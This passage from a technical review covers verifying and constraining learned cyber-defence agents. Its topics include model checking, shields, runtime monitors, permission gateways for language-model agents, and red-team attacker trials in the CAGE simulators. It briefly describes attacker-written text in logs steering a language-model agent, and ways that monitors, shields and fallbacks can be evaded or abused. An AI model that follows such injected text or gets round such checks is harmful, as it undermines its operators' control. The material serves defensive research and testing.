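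Some policies choose each action with a certain probability. If this policy restored nine times in ten and scanned otherwise, *p* would be about 0.33, but a checker that used only the most likely action would still give 0.29. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a method that builds the chain from the policy's actual probabilities.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool for verifying neural-network policies. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the network to find its action and adds every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until none are left, then passes the resulting Markov chain to the model checker Storm. The tool only has to run the network once per state, so the size of the network matters much less than it does for bound propagation, and the number of states the policy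 can reach matters more.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a later paper by the tool's lead developer, applies the tool to the policy with four layers of 512 neurons, which maintains three road bridges on a shared budget. The full decision model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions, but the policy can reach only 27,856 of those states, with 227,468 transitions. In 51 seconds, the tool found a 3.5 per cent probability that a bridge would fail within 20 years under this policy. The best possible policy would have had no failures. The probabilities in the model are artificial, so the result is evidence about the tool and not about bridges.

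Gross also checked the network with altered inputs. When the network always received a date from the last four years of the plan, the probability of failure rose to 7.5 per cent. This suggests that the policy does too little maintenance when any resulting failure would fall outside the period scored in training. A cyber defender trained on simulated incidents of a fixed length could develop the same fault, and ordinary test scores would not reveal it.

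A chain for cyber defence would be harder to trust. The bridge policy sees the true condition of every bridge, and COOL-MC requires a policy without memory. A defender with ordinary sensors can't see every compromise, so it often needs to remember earlier alerts. Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory as an open problem.

The probabilities would also be difficult to justify. An attacker can study a defender and choose the moves it handles worst, whereas wear on a bridge doesn't depend on the maintenance policy's weaknesses. If the attacker in the example reached the server with probability 0.3 per step instead of 0.2, and the chance of no change fell to 0.2, *p* would rise to 0.375. A safety game avoids this problem by assuming the worst possible attacker. The example also treats a restored workstation as permanently safe. If the attacker can keep compromising it, they will eventually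 reach the server, and the operator should ask how likely that is within a week or a month.

### The largest problems so far

The table shows some of the largest or most relevant problems in recent work. The sizes and times for the competition are those of the problems its organisers set, which the tools did not necessarily solve.

| Source | Subject | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | Image classifier | 138 million weights and other parameters | 20 minutes allowed per problem, on average |
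| Ladner and colleagues | Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters | About 100 seconds allowed |
| Ladner and colleagues | Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 100 seconds allowed |
| Gross | Bridge policy | 27,856 reachable states | 51 seconds taken |
| Gross | Bridge policy with altered inputs | 27,210 reachable states | 2,540 seconds taken |

The largest network was the same as in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the problems allow only a single pixel to change. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. One benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. After 1,000 seconds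 each, 2,994 problems still had no answer, including 14 per cent of those for the worst network.

The bridge model has about as many states as the five-host safety game had positions. Following a single policy reduces the number of states that matter, but each extra host would still multiply the size of the full model.

None of these policies defends a computer network. The survey's runtime comparisons use aircraft tasks and simple control problems such as balancing a pole. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), another application of the tool, concerns hospital patients. The malware classifiers are the closest to cyber defence, but they label files and do not decide how to respond. Success on bridges or aircraft shows that the calculations are possible for problems of that size, but it is not evidence that a learned network defender would pass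 verification.

### Small changes and real attackers

Many of the competition's problems involve checking whether a neural network's answer stays the same when every input changes by a small amount. Such changes are a poor description of what an attacker can do to network traffic, though they make sense for images, where a slight change to each pixel leaves the picture looking the same.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) sorts the features of a connection by how much an attacker can control them. An attacker can directly set the destination port, the packet sizes and the flags in a packet's header. Timing statistics are harder to control precisely because they depend partly on the other side. The attacker cannot set the number of bytes the server sends back. A certificate that lets every feature vary slightly therefore covers some changes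 the attacker cannot make.

It also omits changes that are easy to make. Suppose engineers scale each feature to run from 0 to 1. Port 22, for remote logins, and port 443, for web traffic, are then only 0.006 apart, although they serve different purposes. Switching on a flag is a change of 1, the largest possible. A certificate for changes of up to 0.05 would cover switching between these ports but not switching on the flag, although an attacker can easily do either.

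Logs and alerts fit the description even less well. An intruder may delete an entry, add a thousand harmless ones, spread an attack over several weeks or forge an alert. These actions change which entries exist rather than slightly adjusting a number in an existing one.

Results also depend heavily on how much change the test allows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) examines detectors that classify network connections. An exact search certified that two detectors built from decision trees would catch at least 98.8 per cent of attacks when features could change by up to 0.5 on the study's scale. Under the worst attack tried, one neural detector caught 90.9 per cent with changes of up to 0.2, but only 18.7 per cent with changes of up to 0.5. The neural detector's figures come from attacks, not proofs, so a stronger attack might lower them. As the title indicates,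 even a certified detector may miss a new kind of intrusion, which need not resemble a slightly altered version of a known one.

For a defender that chooses responses, a better specification would let everything the attacker controls take any possible value. The tiny network above would fail this specification, because an attacker who floods the login server could push *x* to 2 and raise the isolation score above 1.5. This is a counterexample, not the result of a loose bound. The operator would have to retrain the network or block the isolation with a filter outside it, which the next section discusses.

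### Language-model defenders

According to Li, exact and bound-based methods have not scaled to models with billions of parameters. A language model with eight billion parameters is nearly 60 times the size of the largest network in the 2026 competition. Language models are also harder to verify because they are *transformers*, whose layers use operations that straight lines approximate less well than the max(0, *x*) of the tiny network. The competition's image transformers are kept shallow and narrow because of this difficulty.

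Li instead uses *randomised smoothing*, which needs only the model's answers. The method adds random noise to the features that an attacker controls, runs the model 200 times and takes the most common answer. If the model gives that answer with probability at least *p*, no change smaller than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Here *σ* is the amount of noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and *R* measures the combined change across all the features. The guarantee is statistical, because 200 runs only give an estimate of *p*.

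Li trained two eight-billion-parameter models further on noisy examples, then tested them. On two network traffic datasets, the method correctly classified and certified 55 to 100 per cent of connections at the smallest attack level considered. On a third, it did so for at most 24 per cent, until extra training with noise raised this to 69 per cent for one model and 76 per cent for the other.

These certificates are weak against a real attacker. With *σ* = 0.25, even 200 identical answers show only that *p* is at least 0.966, at the 99.9 per cent confidence Li uses. *R* is then about 0.46, which is smaller than the change of 1 made by switching a single flag. More noise allows larger certificates, but the typical value in Li's results never exceeded 0.96. The guarantee also applies to the vote rather than a single answer, so an operator would have to run the model many times for every connection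 to get it.

Both models classify connections from a list of numerical features. A language-model agent instead reads logs as free text, which may include sentences the attacker wrote, and then chooses among tools. The competition's safeNLP benchmark shows how far verification of text has come. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. Verifiers then try to prove that the small network gives the same answer throughout a box containing several rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and an attacker's own rewording may fall outside the box.

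## Enforcing rules while a defender runs

Engineers who can't verify a defender built on a neural network or a language model can still check each action it chooses before the action takes effect. The defender only proposes actions. A much smaller program, the checker, compares each proposal with a set of rules, then carries it out, replaces it or refuses it. Only the checker holds the credentials for the firewall and other tools, so the defender can't bypass it. The argument that the checker enforces the rules doesn't depend on how the defender chooses actions, so it still holds if the operator retrains or replaces the defender.

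A *shield* is a checker that looks ahead and permits an action only if, according to a model, the defender can still maintain a safety property afterwards.

### One proposed isolation

Suppose the defender in Hsain and Almuhammadi's five-host network proposes to isolate the database server. The two rules are as before: at least three hosts must keep running, and the database and the backup server must never both be compromised or destroyed. A shield handles the proposal in four steps:

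1. It reads the current position, which includes the status of every host and the number of destruction attempts so far.
2. It works out the position that would follow the isolation.
3. It looks up whether that position is in the winning region, the set of positions from which a successful defence exists. Engineers have computed this region beforehand.
4. If the position is in the region, the shield sends the order to the network. Otherwise it blocks the order.

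The first and last of the table's three results use positions from Hsain and Almuhammadi's sample play, and the second uses an invented variation. In all three, the attacker has at least one of its two destruction attempts left.

| Position | Proposal | Hosts running afterwards | Attacker's next move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker holds the gateway, workstation and database | Isolate the database | 4 | Can destroy one, leaving 3 | Permitted |
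| Attacker holds the gateway and database; backup server already isolated | Isolate the database | 3 | Can destroy the gateway, leaving 2 | Refused |
| Attacker holds the gateway; workstation destroyed and database isolated | Isolate the gateway | 2 | Rule already broken | Refused |

The shield blocks the second proposal because the attacker could break the rule before the defender's next turn. A check of only the immediate result would allow the proposal, because three hosts would still be running. In the third position, the shield would also block the defender from doing nothing, since the attacker could then destroy the gateway and leave two hosts running. The defender has to bring a host back into service, for example by repairing the workstation.

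### What a shield guarantees

At each position in the winning region, the shield permits only the defender's actions that keep play in the region. The attacker can't take play outside either, because the region excludes every position from which the attacker could do so. Play that starts in the region therefore never reaches an unsafe position. The shield always has an action to permit, because the region also excludes positions without a safe action.

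The shield depends on its model of the network. If an intruder uses a link that the engineers left out, the network can end up outside the winning region, where the shield has no safe action to offer. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models with uncertain transition probabilities and gives a condition under which a shield never gets stuck. Every action the shield permits must lead to a position where it again permits some action, whichever of the possible transitions occurs. Allowing for more possible transitions makes this condition harder to meet, so modelling more cautiously may leave the defender fewer actions.

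### Shields before and after the learner

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took shields, which earlier researchers had proposed for conventional systems, and adapted them to programs that learn by trial and reward. One of its examples is a 100-litre water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. Up to two litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and after each change the valve has to keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the program from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six more litres could flow in before the valve can close again.

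This shield enforces a rule about a sequence of actions, so it has to track how recently the valve changed. A network operator might similarly require a restored server to stay in service for ten minutes before the defender can restore it again.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. It can sit in front of the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit behind the learner and replace its choice only if that choice is unsafe. The second arrangement suits an operator who has bought a finished product, because it works with a policy that no longer learns. It also requires the shield to stay on after training, since a learner whose unsafe choices were always corrected may never stop making them.

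Both kinds of shield block an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. The replacement a shield chooses may be useless, however, because the basic construction allows any safe action. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's model, a shield could replace isolating an infected database with repairing a host that is working normally, which has no effect. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the learner rank its preferred actions so that the shield can use the first safe one. A defender might list blocking the database's outgoing traffic as its second choice.

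### Shields that accept some risk

Most actions on a real network have some chance of going wrong. A shield that excluded every risk might block nearly all of them, so researchers have developed shields meant to keep the probability of a bad outcome below a limit. A common version blocks an action if its risk is too far above the lowest risk achievable from the current state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such shields can permit several actions whose combined risk exceeds the limit.

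The same problem affects any check applied to one step at a time. Suppose an operator accepts up to a 10 per cent chance of a payroll outage during an incident, and the checker permits any change with a risk of 5 per cent or less. If the defender makes three changes, each with an independent 4 per cent risk, the checker permits all three, but the chance of an outage is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5 per cent.

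Keeping a running total helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee the limit and permit every policy that respects it. In an invented example similar to their proof, an attack is equally likely to hit site A or site B. At either site, the defender can restore a server, which is safe, or keep watching, which always loses the server. The operator accepts a 50 per cent chance of a loss. Watching only at A or only at B is therefore acceptable, but watching at both makes a loss certain. When an attack hits A, the shield has no information about what the defender would have done at B. To guarantee the limit, it has to forbid watching at one of the sites, which blocks the acceptable policy of watching only there.

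Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that accepts no risk. An optimistic shield assumes the best about those paths. It gives a weaker guarantee, and in the experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third method starts with a cautious shield and permits more choices from recorded histories as long as the total risk stays within the limit. Its shields were safe and much more permissive than the other safe shields, but the method can require many recordings and assumes that engineers know the probabilities in the model.

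### Shields for imperfect sensors

The shields described so far need to know the true state of the network. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, adapt a shield of this kind to a system whose sensors make mistakes. They estimate the error rates from labelled data, with a confidence interval for each. At every step, their method tracks the beliefs about the true state that fit these intervals and everything observed so far. It permits an action only if the action is likely enough to be safe under all of those beliefs.

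For example, suppose that doing nothing is safe only if the database is clean, and that there is a 30 per cent chance it is compromised. The defender runs a scan that never flags a clean database, and the scan finds nothing. If the scan misses 10 per cent of compromises, the probability that the database is clean rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96 per cent. If the interval for the miss rate extends to 20 per cent, the probability could be as low as 92 per cent. If the required probability is 95 per cent, a shield that relied only on the 10 per cent estimate would let the defender do nothing, but Scarbro and Mangal's would not.

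Their guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds with high probability over the data used to build the intervals. They tested the method on four tasks, including steering an aircraft along a runway, but not on network defence. The version with the full guarantee was too slow for their largest models. A faster version based on sampling handled larger models but doesn't have the same guarantee.

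An attacker can also make the intervals wrong. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026), a simulated attacker has a new exploit that the network's sensors detect 10 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary one. An interval based on the ordinary exploit might put the miss rate between 3 and 8 per cent, when the true rate for the new one is 90 per cent.

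### Monitors for broken assumptions

A *runtime monitor* watches a running system and reports when a stated property or assumption fails. It can complement a shield by checking the model the shield depends on. For the five-host network, one monitor could compare each connection with the list of links in the model, and another could check whether repairs finish within the time the model allows. If either reports a failure, the shield's guarantee may no longer apply.

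Such monitors are often simple enough to verify because they only have to store a few facts about past events. But they report a problem after it has happened, and somebody still has to decide what the defender should do next. They also check only what they observe, so a monitor that reads connection logs will miss an unlisted link if the intruder keeps it out of the logs.

### A detector for unfamiliar situations

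Engineers also want to know whether a learned defender's current situation resembles those it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* describes a detector that Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos built to check this for their behaviour-tree defender in the CAGE-2 simulation.

The researchers recorded the defender in 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of two scripted attackers, which took almost 27 hours per attacker. One attacker takes over each part of the network before moving to the next, and the other heads straight for the critical server. Each record contains what the defender observed, what it did and what it observed next. While the defender runs, the detector looks up each new step in these records and flags the step if its probability in them is at or below a chosen threshold.

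The researchers then ran 1,000 new episodes against each attacker and counted those with at least one flag.

| Threshold | Episodes flagged, gradual attacker | Episodes flagged, direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The attackers in this test were the same as in the records, so the flags are probably false alarms. With a threshold of zero, the detector flags only steps that are not in the records, and false alarms are rare. A slightly higher threshold makes it almost useless. If the probability is a share of all recorded steps, a threshold of 0.00001 is ten occurrences per million steps, and ordinary episodes evidently contain many steps that rare.

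In another test, the attacker switched from the gradual to the direct strategy partway through an episode. The detector flagged the change on the next step, and the defender restored the affected machine before changing its own strategy. No episode then had more than two flagged steps. When the researchers removed the restoration, the network kept moving into unfamiliar states. To make the direct attacker's strategy unknown, they also removed the records and policy for that attacker, and they report that the detector still noticed the switch promptly. But they do not say what share of switches it missed, so the test does not establish a detection rate. All the results come from the simulator.

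A detector of unfamiliar situations may also flag something harmless, such as a new server, and would miss an attack made up of familiar steps. The later work by Potteiger and colleagues shows how much can depend on noticing a change. A leading CAGE-2 defender scored about −15 and −17 against the two scripted attackers. Against an attacker trained to use the stealthy exploit and to flood machines with traffic, it scored −894, and the attacker disrupted the critical server in 63 per cent of steps. Retraining the defender improved its score to −40. The researchers did not test whether a detector would have noticed this attacker. A detector that relied on the same sensors as the defender might often miss the stealthy exploit, because a step with an undetected exploit can look like one in which nothing happened.

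Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, extended the monitored behaviour tree so that it also infers the attacker's latest action. It identified the action and the target host correctly in 95.3 per cent of steps for the direct attacker, 77.7 per cent for the gradual one and 83.8 per cent for one that switched. The researchers trained it using the attacker's true actions as labels, which they took from the simulator and which a real network does not provide. If the tree has no learned model of an attacker, it makes no prediction and records what it observed for later analysis.

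### Permission rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by naming a tool and supplying details, such as "isolate host 10.0.2.77". A gateway outside the model can check this request against the operator's rules before it is carried out. This matters because alerts and logs may contain text written by the attacker, which the model may treat as an instruction. Such text can't change the gateway's rules, but it can still influence which permitted actions the agent chooses.

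Amazon Web Services designed Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, so that other programs can analyse the rules mathematically. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar allows a request *r* only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does:

*P*(*r*) ∧ ¬*F*(*r*).

A solver can work with this formula much as it does with a firewall's. Suppose an operator's rules let the agent isolate workstations, and a colleague adds a rule that permits isolating any host with a severe alert. The operator can use the solver to check whether the new rules allow any request that the old ones refused. It might return a request to isolate the payroll server during a severe alert. If the operator then forbids isolating the payroll server, the solver can confirm that no such request will pass. This stays true even if people add more "permit" rules later, because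 a matching "forbid" rule always takes priority.

The analysis assumes that the facts supplied to the gateway are correct. An attacker who can trigger a severe alert on a file server could use the colleague's rule to make the agent disconnect the server. A rule based on the operator's own inventory of hosts would be harder to exploit.

Cedar also evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. To limit the agent to three isolations an hour, the gateway has to keep the count and supply it with each request. If two agents can make requests at once, the gateway has to handle the requests one at a time. Otherwise, Cedar might check both against the same count and allow both, exceeding the limit.

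Strict rules can also stop the agent from finishing legitimate work. An operator can measure this by giving the agent the same incidents with and without the gateway, then comparing how many it resolves and how long it takes.

### Whether a verified filter makes the defender trustworthy

Vendors might present a verified filter as a reason to trust the whole defender, and the claim has some merit for harms that the rules describe. If the model is accurate, a shield stops even a badly trained defender from breaking the rules, which limits *C*, the cost of a needless action.

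The rules may leave out important harms, though. In the second row of the earlier table, the shield blocks the defender from isolating the infected database, so the attacker keeps access to its contents. Neither rule covers data theft, so copying every customer record doesn't count as a violation. The shield has enforced its rules correctly but blocked the response the company probably needed most.

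A defender can also follow every rule and perform badly, as it did in the fully linked version of the five-host network. Passing the filter does not mean an action is needed.

Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. A defender might disconnect the mail server, the file server and the order system, each for a plausible reason, until nobody in the company can work. A rule that limits the total would prevent this, but to enforce it the shield has to track how many servers are offline or how many isolations the defender has ordered. This makes the model larger, since a counter that runs from zero to ten multiplies the number of positions by up to 11.

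### Choosing a safe fallback

When a checker refuses an action or a monitor reports a broken assumption, the defender still needs a response, which engineers often call the *safe fallback*. A factory robot may be able to stop and wait for help, but an attacker on a network can continue while the defender waits. In the third row of the table, waiting would let the attacker break the rule on its next move.

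As its fallback, the behaviour-tree defender restores the affected machine. This may remove the attacker but interrupts service, so CAGE-2 penalises each restoration. Asking a person to decide leaves the network exposed until they respond, so the defender needs something to do in the meantime.

An invented example shows how the best choice depends on *q*, the probability that an attack is real. Suppose a person will take over soon. Until then, a real attack on the database costs 2,000 a minute if nothing stops it. Isolating the database prevents this loss but costs 500 a minute. Blocking only its outgoing internet traffic prevents 90 per cent of the loss and costs 50 a minute. As in the rule for acting without approval, the costs of these actions count only if there is no attack. The table gives the expected loss per minute.

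| Probability of a real attack | Do nothing | Block outgoing traffic | Isolate the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 51.5 | 495 |
| 10% | 200 | 65 | 450 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 185 | 50 |

Each response is the best in one row, so none is a safe fallback in every situation. A partial block is a reasonable default when *q* is uncertain, because its losses vary least. The detector's flag shows only that a step was unfamiliar. To estimate *q*, the operator would also need to know how often unfamiliar steps turn out to be attacks.

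The fallback also has to work when the shield's model is wrong, since that is one of the times the defender will need it. If the model left out a link to the backup server, for example, a fallback that restores machines from that server might reinstall files that the attacker has altered. Engineers should therefore justify the fallback without relying on any assumption whose failure would trigger it. They also have to consider attackers who trigger it deliberately. An intruder who can produce unfamiliar events at will could keep a server offline by making the defender restore it repeatedly.

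## Trials in simulators and on test networks

Engineers run a defender against staged attacks to find out how often its actions are needed and how well they work. Most of these trials take place in simulators, because a defender that learns by trial and error can't practise on a company's working network.

### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

CybORG is a simulator of attacks on computer networks, and the CAGE challenges are public competitions built on it. Entrants submit defenders, and the organisers rank them by average score. Several of the studies described earlier used the 13-host network from the second challenge, CAGE-2. According to *Ask the Expert* (2026), that network has three subnets, and during each *episode*, or simulated incident, the defender sees alerts and records of sessions but not the true state of each host.

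CAGE Challenge 4, or CAGE 4, is larger. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a headquarters network, two deployed networks and a contractor's network, where the attacker starts. Five defenders work as a team, and each sees only its own part of the network. Simulated users work throughout the episode, and occasionally one falls for a phishing email and lets the attacker into another host. Each 500-step episode has a planning phase and two missions, which change the rules about which zones may communicate.

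The main defensive actions are:

- *Analyse*, which examines a host for signs of an intrusion and takes two steps;
- *Remove*, which deletes malicious processes and takes three steps;
- *Restore*, which returns a host to a clean state and takes five steps, during which users can't work on it;
- deploying a decoy, which takes two steps;
- blocking or allowing traffic between zones.

The standard attacker follows a script. It records how far it has got on each host and picks its next action with probabilities that stay the same whatever the defenders do. For example, if it fully controls a host but has not yet searched the surrounding subnet, it searches half the time and otherwise attacks the host's services.

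The team loses points when users can't do their work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes an attack on a critical service. A perfect score would be about zero. The losses are added into a single total, so the score doesn't show whether the team missed attacks or disrupted users with needless actions.

### An audit of CAGE 4

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the benchmark with the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. KEEP represents the network as a graph of connected items. H-MARL Expert divides the job into smaller tasks and uses expert rules to choose between them. When they ran the released software again, the scores were close to the published ones: KEEP scored −191 against a published −194, and H-MARL Expert −131 against −130. A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593, so both clearly help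 against the standard attacker.

KEEP does not always respond to a situation in the same way, because it gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. Rice and colleagues ran it four times on the same 100 starting scenarios, with different draws each time. The standard deviation was 59.4 points between runs of the same scenario and 21.0 points between scenarios. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the share due to KEEP's own draws was

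59.4² / (59.4² + 21.0²) = 88.9 per cent.

This includes knock-on effects, since a different action by KEEP changes what the attacker and users do next. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 72 to almost 100 per cent, but it still means that most of the difference between episodes came from luck. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, more than the 4.65 points separating the top two entries in the competition.

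Making KEEP always take its most probable action removes chance from its choices, but when Rice and colleagues did this, its score on the same scenarios fell from −187 to −552. Anyone who verified only KEEP's most probable actions would therefore be studying a much worse defender than the one with the published score.

The second finding concerns the simulator's one-point penalty for every Restore order, which the challenge's published reward tables omit. KEEP gave 77.46 Restore orders per episode and H-MARL gave 37.20. The penalty accounts for 41.4 per cent of KEEP's loss of 187.32, and for about 40 of the 51 points separating the two defenders. Some penalty is reasonable, because restoring a host takes it out of service, but the value of one point is arbitrary. An operator who can rebuild machines easily might find the two defenders almost equally good.

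The simulator also ignores orders sent to a defender that is still carrying out an earlier action. It returns no error but still deducts points for the ignored Restores. Both released defenders check whether they are busy before giving an order. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its score fell from −136 to −282, although it carried out the same actions at every step.

Experiments on human oversight could easily go wrong for the same reason. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple supervising program that ordered a Restore whenever it saw a compromised host. When the program didn't wait for the defenders to be free, only 60.5 per cent of the orders it sent to KEEP took effect, and 35.8 per cent of those it sent to H-MARL. They at first concluded that H-MARL was harder to direct, but most of the difference disappeared once the program waited.

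The audit also provides a rare measurement of how often a learned defender's actions are needed. In 45.6 per cent of KEEP's Restores, the attacker was on the host just before the action completed. A random choice among the hosts KEEP could restore would have picked a compromised one 18.9 per cent of the time, so KEEP did much better than chance, but more than half of its restorations were of clean machines. If *q* is 0.456, the rule for acting without approval justifies a restoration only when the damage it prevents is at least 1.2 times the harm a needless one causes. The 45.6 per cent figure depends heavily on the definition of a correct action. It rises to 71.6 per cent if any host with an alert since its last cleaning counts as a correct target, because many alerts come from harmless activity by users.

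A score may not carry over to a retrained defender either. Rice and colleagues corrected some faults in KEEP's training program and trained KEEP from scratch three times. The new versions averaged −190, −219 and −317, though two of the three were still improving when training stopped. An operator who retrains a defender on data from their own network should therefore test the retrained version as they would a new product.

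### How much a series of successes proves

An average score is of little use to an operator who is worried about one serious failure, such as the defender cutting off the payroll server. For this purpose, the operator can count how many trials pass without the failure. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

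(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

An upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate may be too high. If each trial is one isolation and the defender performs 200 a week, failing at that rate would mean cutting off the payroll server twice a week. Reducing the bound to 0.01 per cent takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure among them would leave the bound higher.

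The trials also have to be independent. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's version of the evaluation program produces at most 12 different scenarios when it splits the work among 12 processes. A test of 100 episodes then repeats each scenario eight or nine times. If a failure depends only on the scenario, the operator has run only 12 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 22 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

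The most difficult requirement is that the trials be representative, meaning that each condition arises as often in testing as it will in service. An attacker who can choose the conditions makes the trials unrepresentative. Suppose a defender always fails if an alert arrives while a backup is starting, which happens in one trial out of 1,000. The defender has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials. The 1 per cent bound is then correct for alerts that arrive at random, because the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent. But an attacker who discovers the weakness can trigger an alert as the backup starts every night, and the defender will fail every time.

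More trials would probably expose this weakness, but there may be rarer ones, and the attacker needs only one. Testers therefore also have to look for the conditions in which the defender does worst.

### Attackers that do more damage

Rice and colleagues needed very little searching to find a more damaging attacker for CAGE 4. They wrote Wrecker by hand, changing some of the standard attacker's probabilities and specifying which hosts it should favour. Wrecker takes control of hosts faster, spends more of its time damaging services, and keeps returning to hosts it already controls. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. With the new probabilities but the standard attacker's random choice of host, KEEP scored −317, so most of the extra damage came from returning to the same hosts.

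Part of this fall is due to Wrecker being more destructive, so any defender would lose more points to it. But judging by the audit's figures, a rule-based defender that could see the true state of every host would score about −275 against Wrecker. Most of KEEP's loss was therefore avoidable in principle, although no real defender has complete information.

Testing against varied attackers does not guarantee that any of them is strong. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight other scripted attackers, and seven of them did less damage than the standard one.

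Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, automated the search with three language models. The first summarises the records of earlier attacks, the second plans a strategy, and the third turns the plan into a program that attacks the defender in a simulator. The outcome is used as the reward for training the planner. The programs may use only information that an attacker could observe. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner for each defender, so each attacker had been trained against its target.

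The table compares Trident with the simulator's default attacker and with a more conventional attacker. Like Trident, the conventional attacker was trained against each defender, and it learned to choose one action at a time. The first four defenders were tested in CAGE 4 and the last in Cyberwheel, another simulator, where scores can be positive. In both simulators, a lower score is worse for the defender.

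| Defender | Default attacker | Conventional learned attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Five separately trained agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| Cyberwheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

Masukawa and colleagues summarise the CAGE 4 results as an average loss of performance of 628 per cent. This average depends heavily on each defender's baseline score against the default attacker. The second version of H-MARL has the smallest percentage loss, at 138 per cent, but its score fell by about 1,300 points against Trident, while H-MARL Expert's fell by only about 720. The scores themselves are a better guide, and all five defenders scored far worse against Trident than against the default attacker.

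As the middle column shows, the conventional learned attacker did less damage than the default script against the second version of H-MARL, even though it had trained against that defender. A tester who had tried only this attacker might have concluded that the defender was robust. On Cyberwheel, the same kind of attacker did slightly more damage than Trident. Neither method reliably finds the worst attack, so each score is only a lower bound on the damage a defender could allow.

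The trials may also exaggerate the danger in practice. A real attacker might be unable to rehearse thousands of times against a copy of the defender, although one who can buy the same product may come close. The defenders also stayed fixed while the attackers learned, whereas Hsain and Almuhammadi trained both sides together.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) combines the two approaches. A language model sets the attacker's objectives, and a trained controller chooses each action against H-MARL Expert. The paper reports that language models working alone could not sustain a multi-stage attack. In Trident, however, even an untrained planner reduced KEEP's score to −499, counting only the programs that ran without errors. One possible reason for the difference is that Trident's models write a whole program in advance, so they don't have to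 keep track of hundreds of separate decisions.

### Language models as defenders

Castro and colleagues tested language models as defenders in CAGE 4. One team consisted entirely of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the other of a version of KEEP that they had trained to exchange short messages. Both teams faced the standard attacker and four variants that were more aggressive, stealthier, more focused on attacking critical services, or more focused on degrading ordinary ones. The KEEP team averaged −493 and the language-model team −2,547. Against the attacker that focused on critical services, the language models did worse than no defence.

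Each experiment had only two episodes, so the averages are rough, but the gap is much larger than the variation between attackers. The comparison also favoured KEEP, which had trained on the CAGE 4 score. Castro and colleagues did not tell the language models about the score because they wanted to see how the models would reason about a realistic incident. Their instructions did explain that restoring a machine disrupts users, which may be why one model they studied in detail avoided restoring machines.

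That model, o3-mini, had worked alongside four copies of KEEP. It sometimes misread the other defenders' messages, for example by attributing a warning to the wrong defender. It also often ordered an analysis while it was still deploying a decoy. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator would have discarded such orders, so the models' scores partly reflect a rule that nobody had explained to them.

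The GPT-4o-mini team was also much slower, taking an average of 78 minutes per experiment compared with 45 seconds for KEEP, not counting KEEP's training. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current language model would do. Using a current model would not fix the problems with the comparison, however, and a new trial would have to give the language models the same information about the rules and costs that KEEP learns from training.

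### A defender trained on a test network

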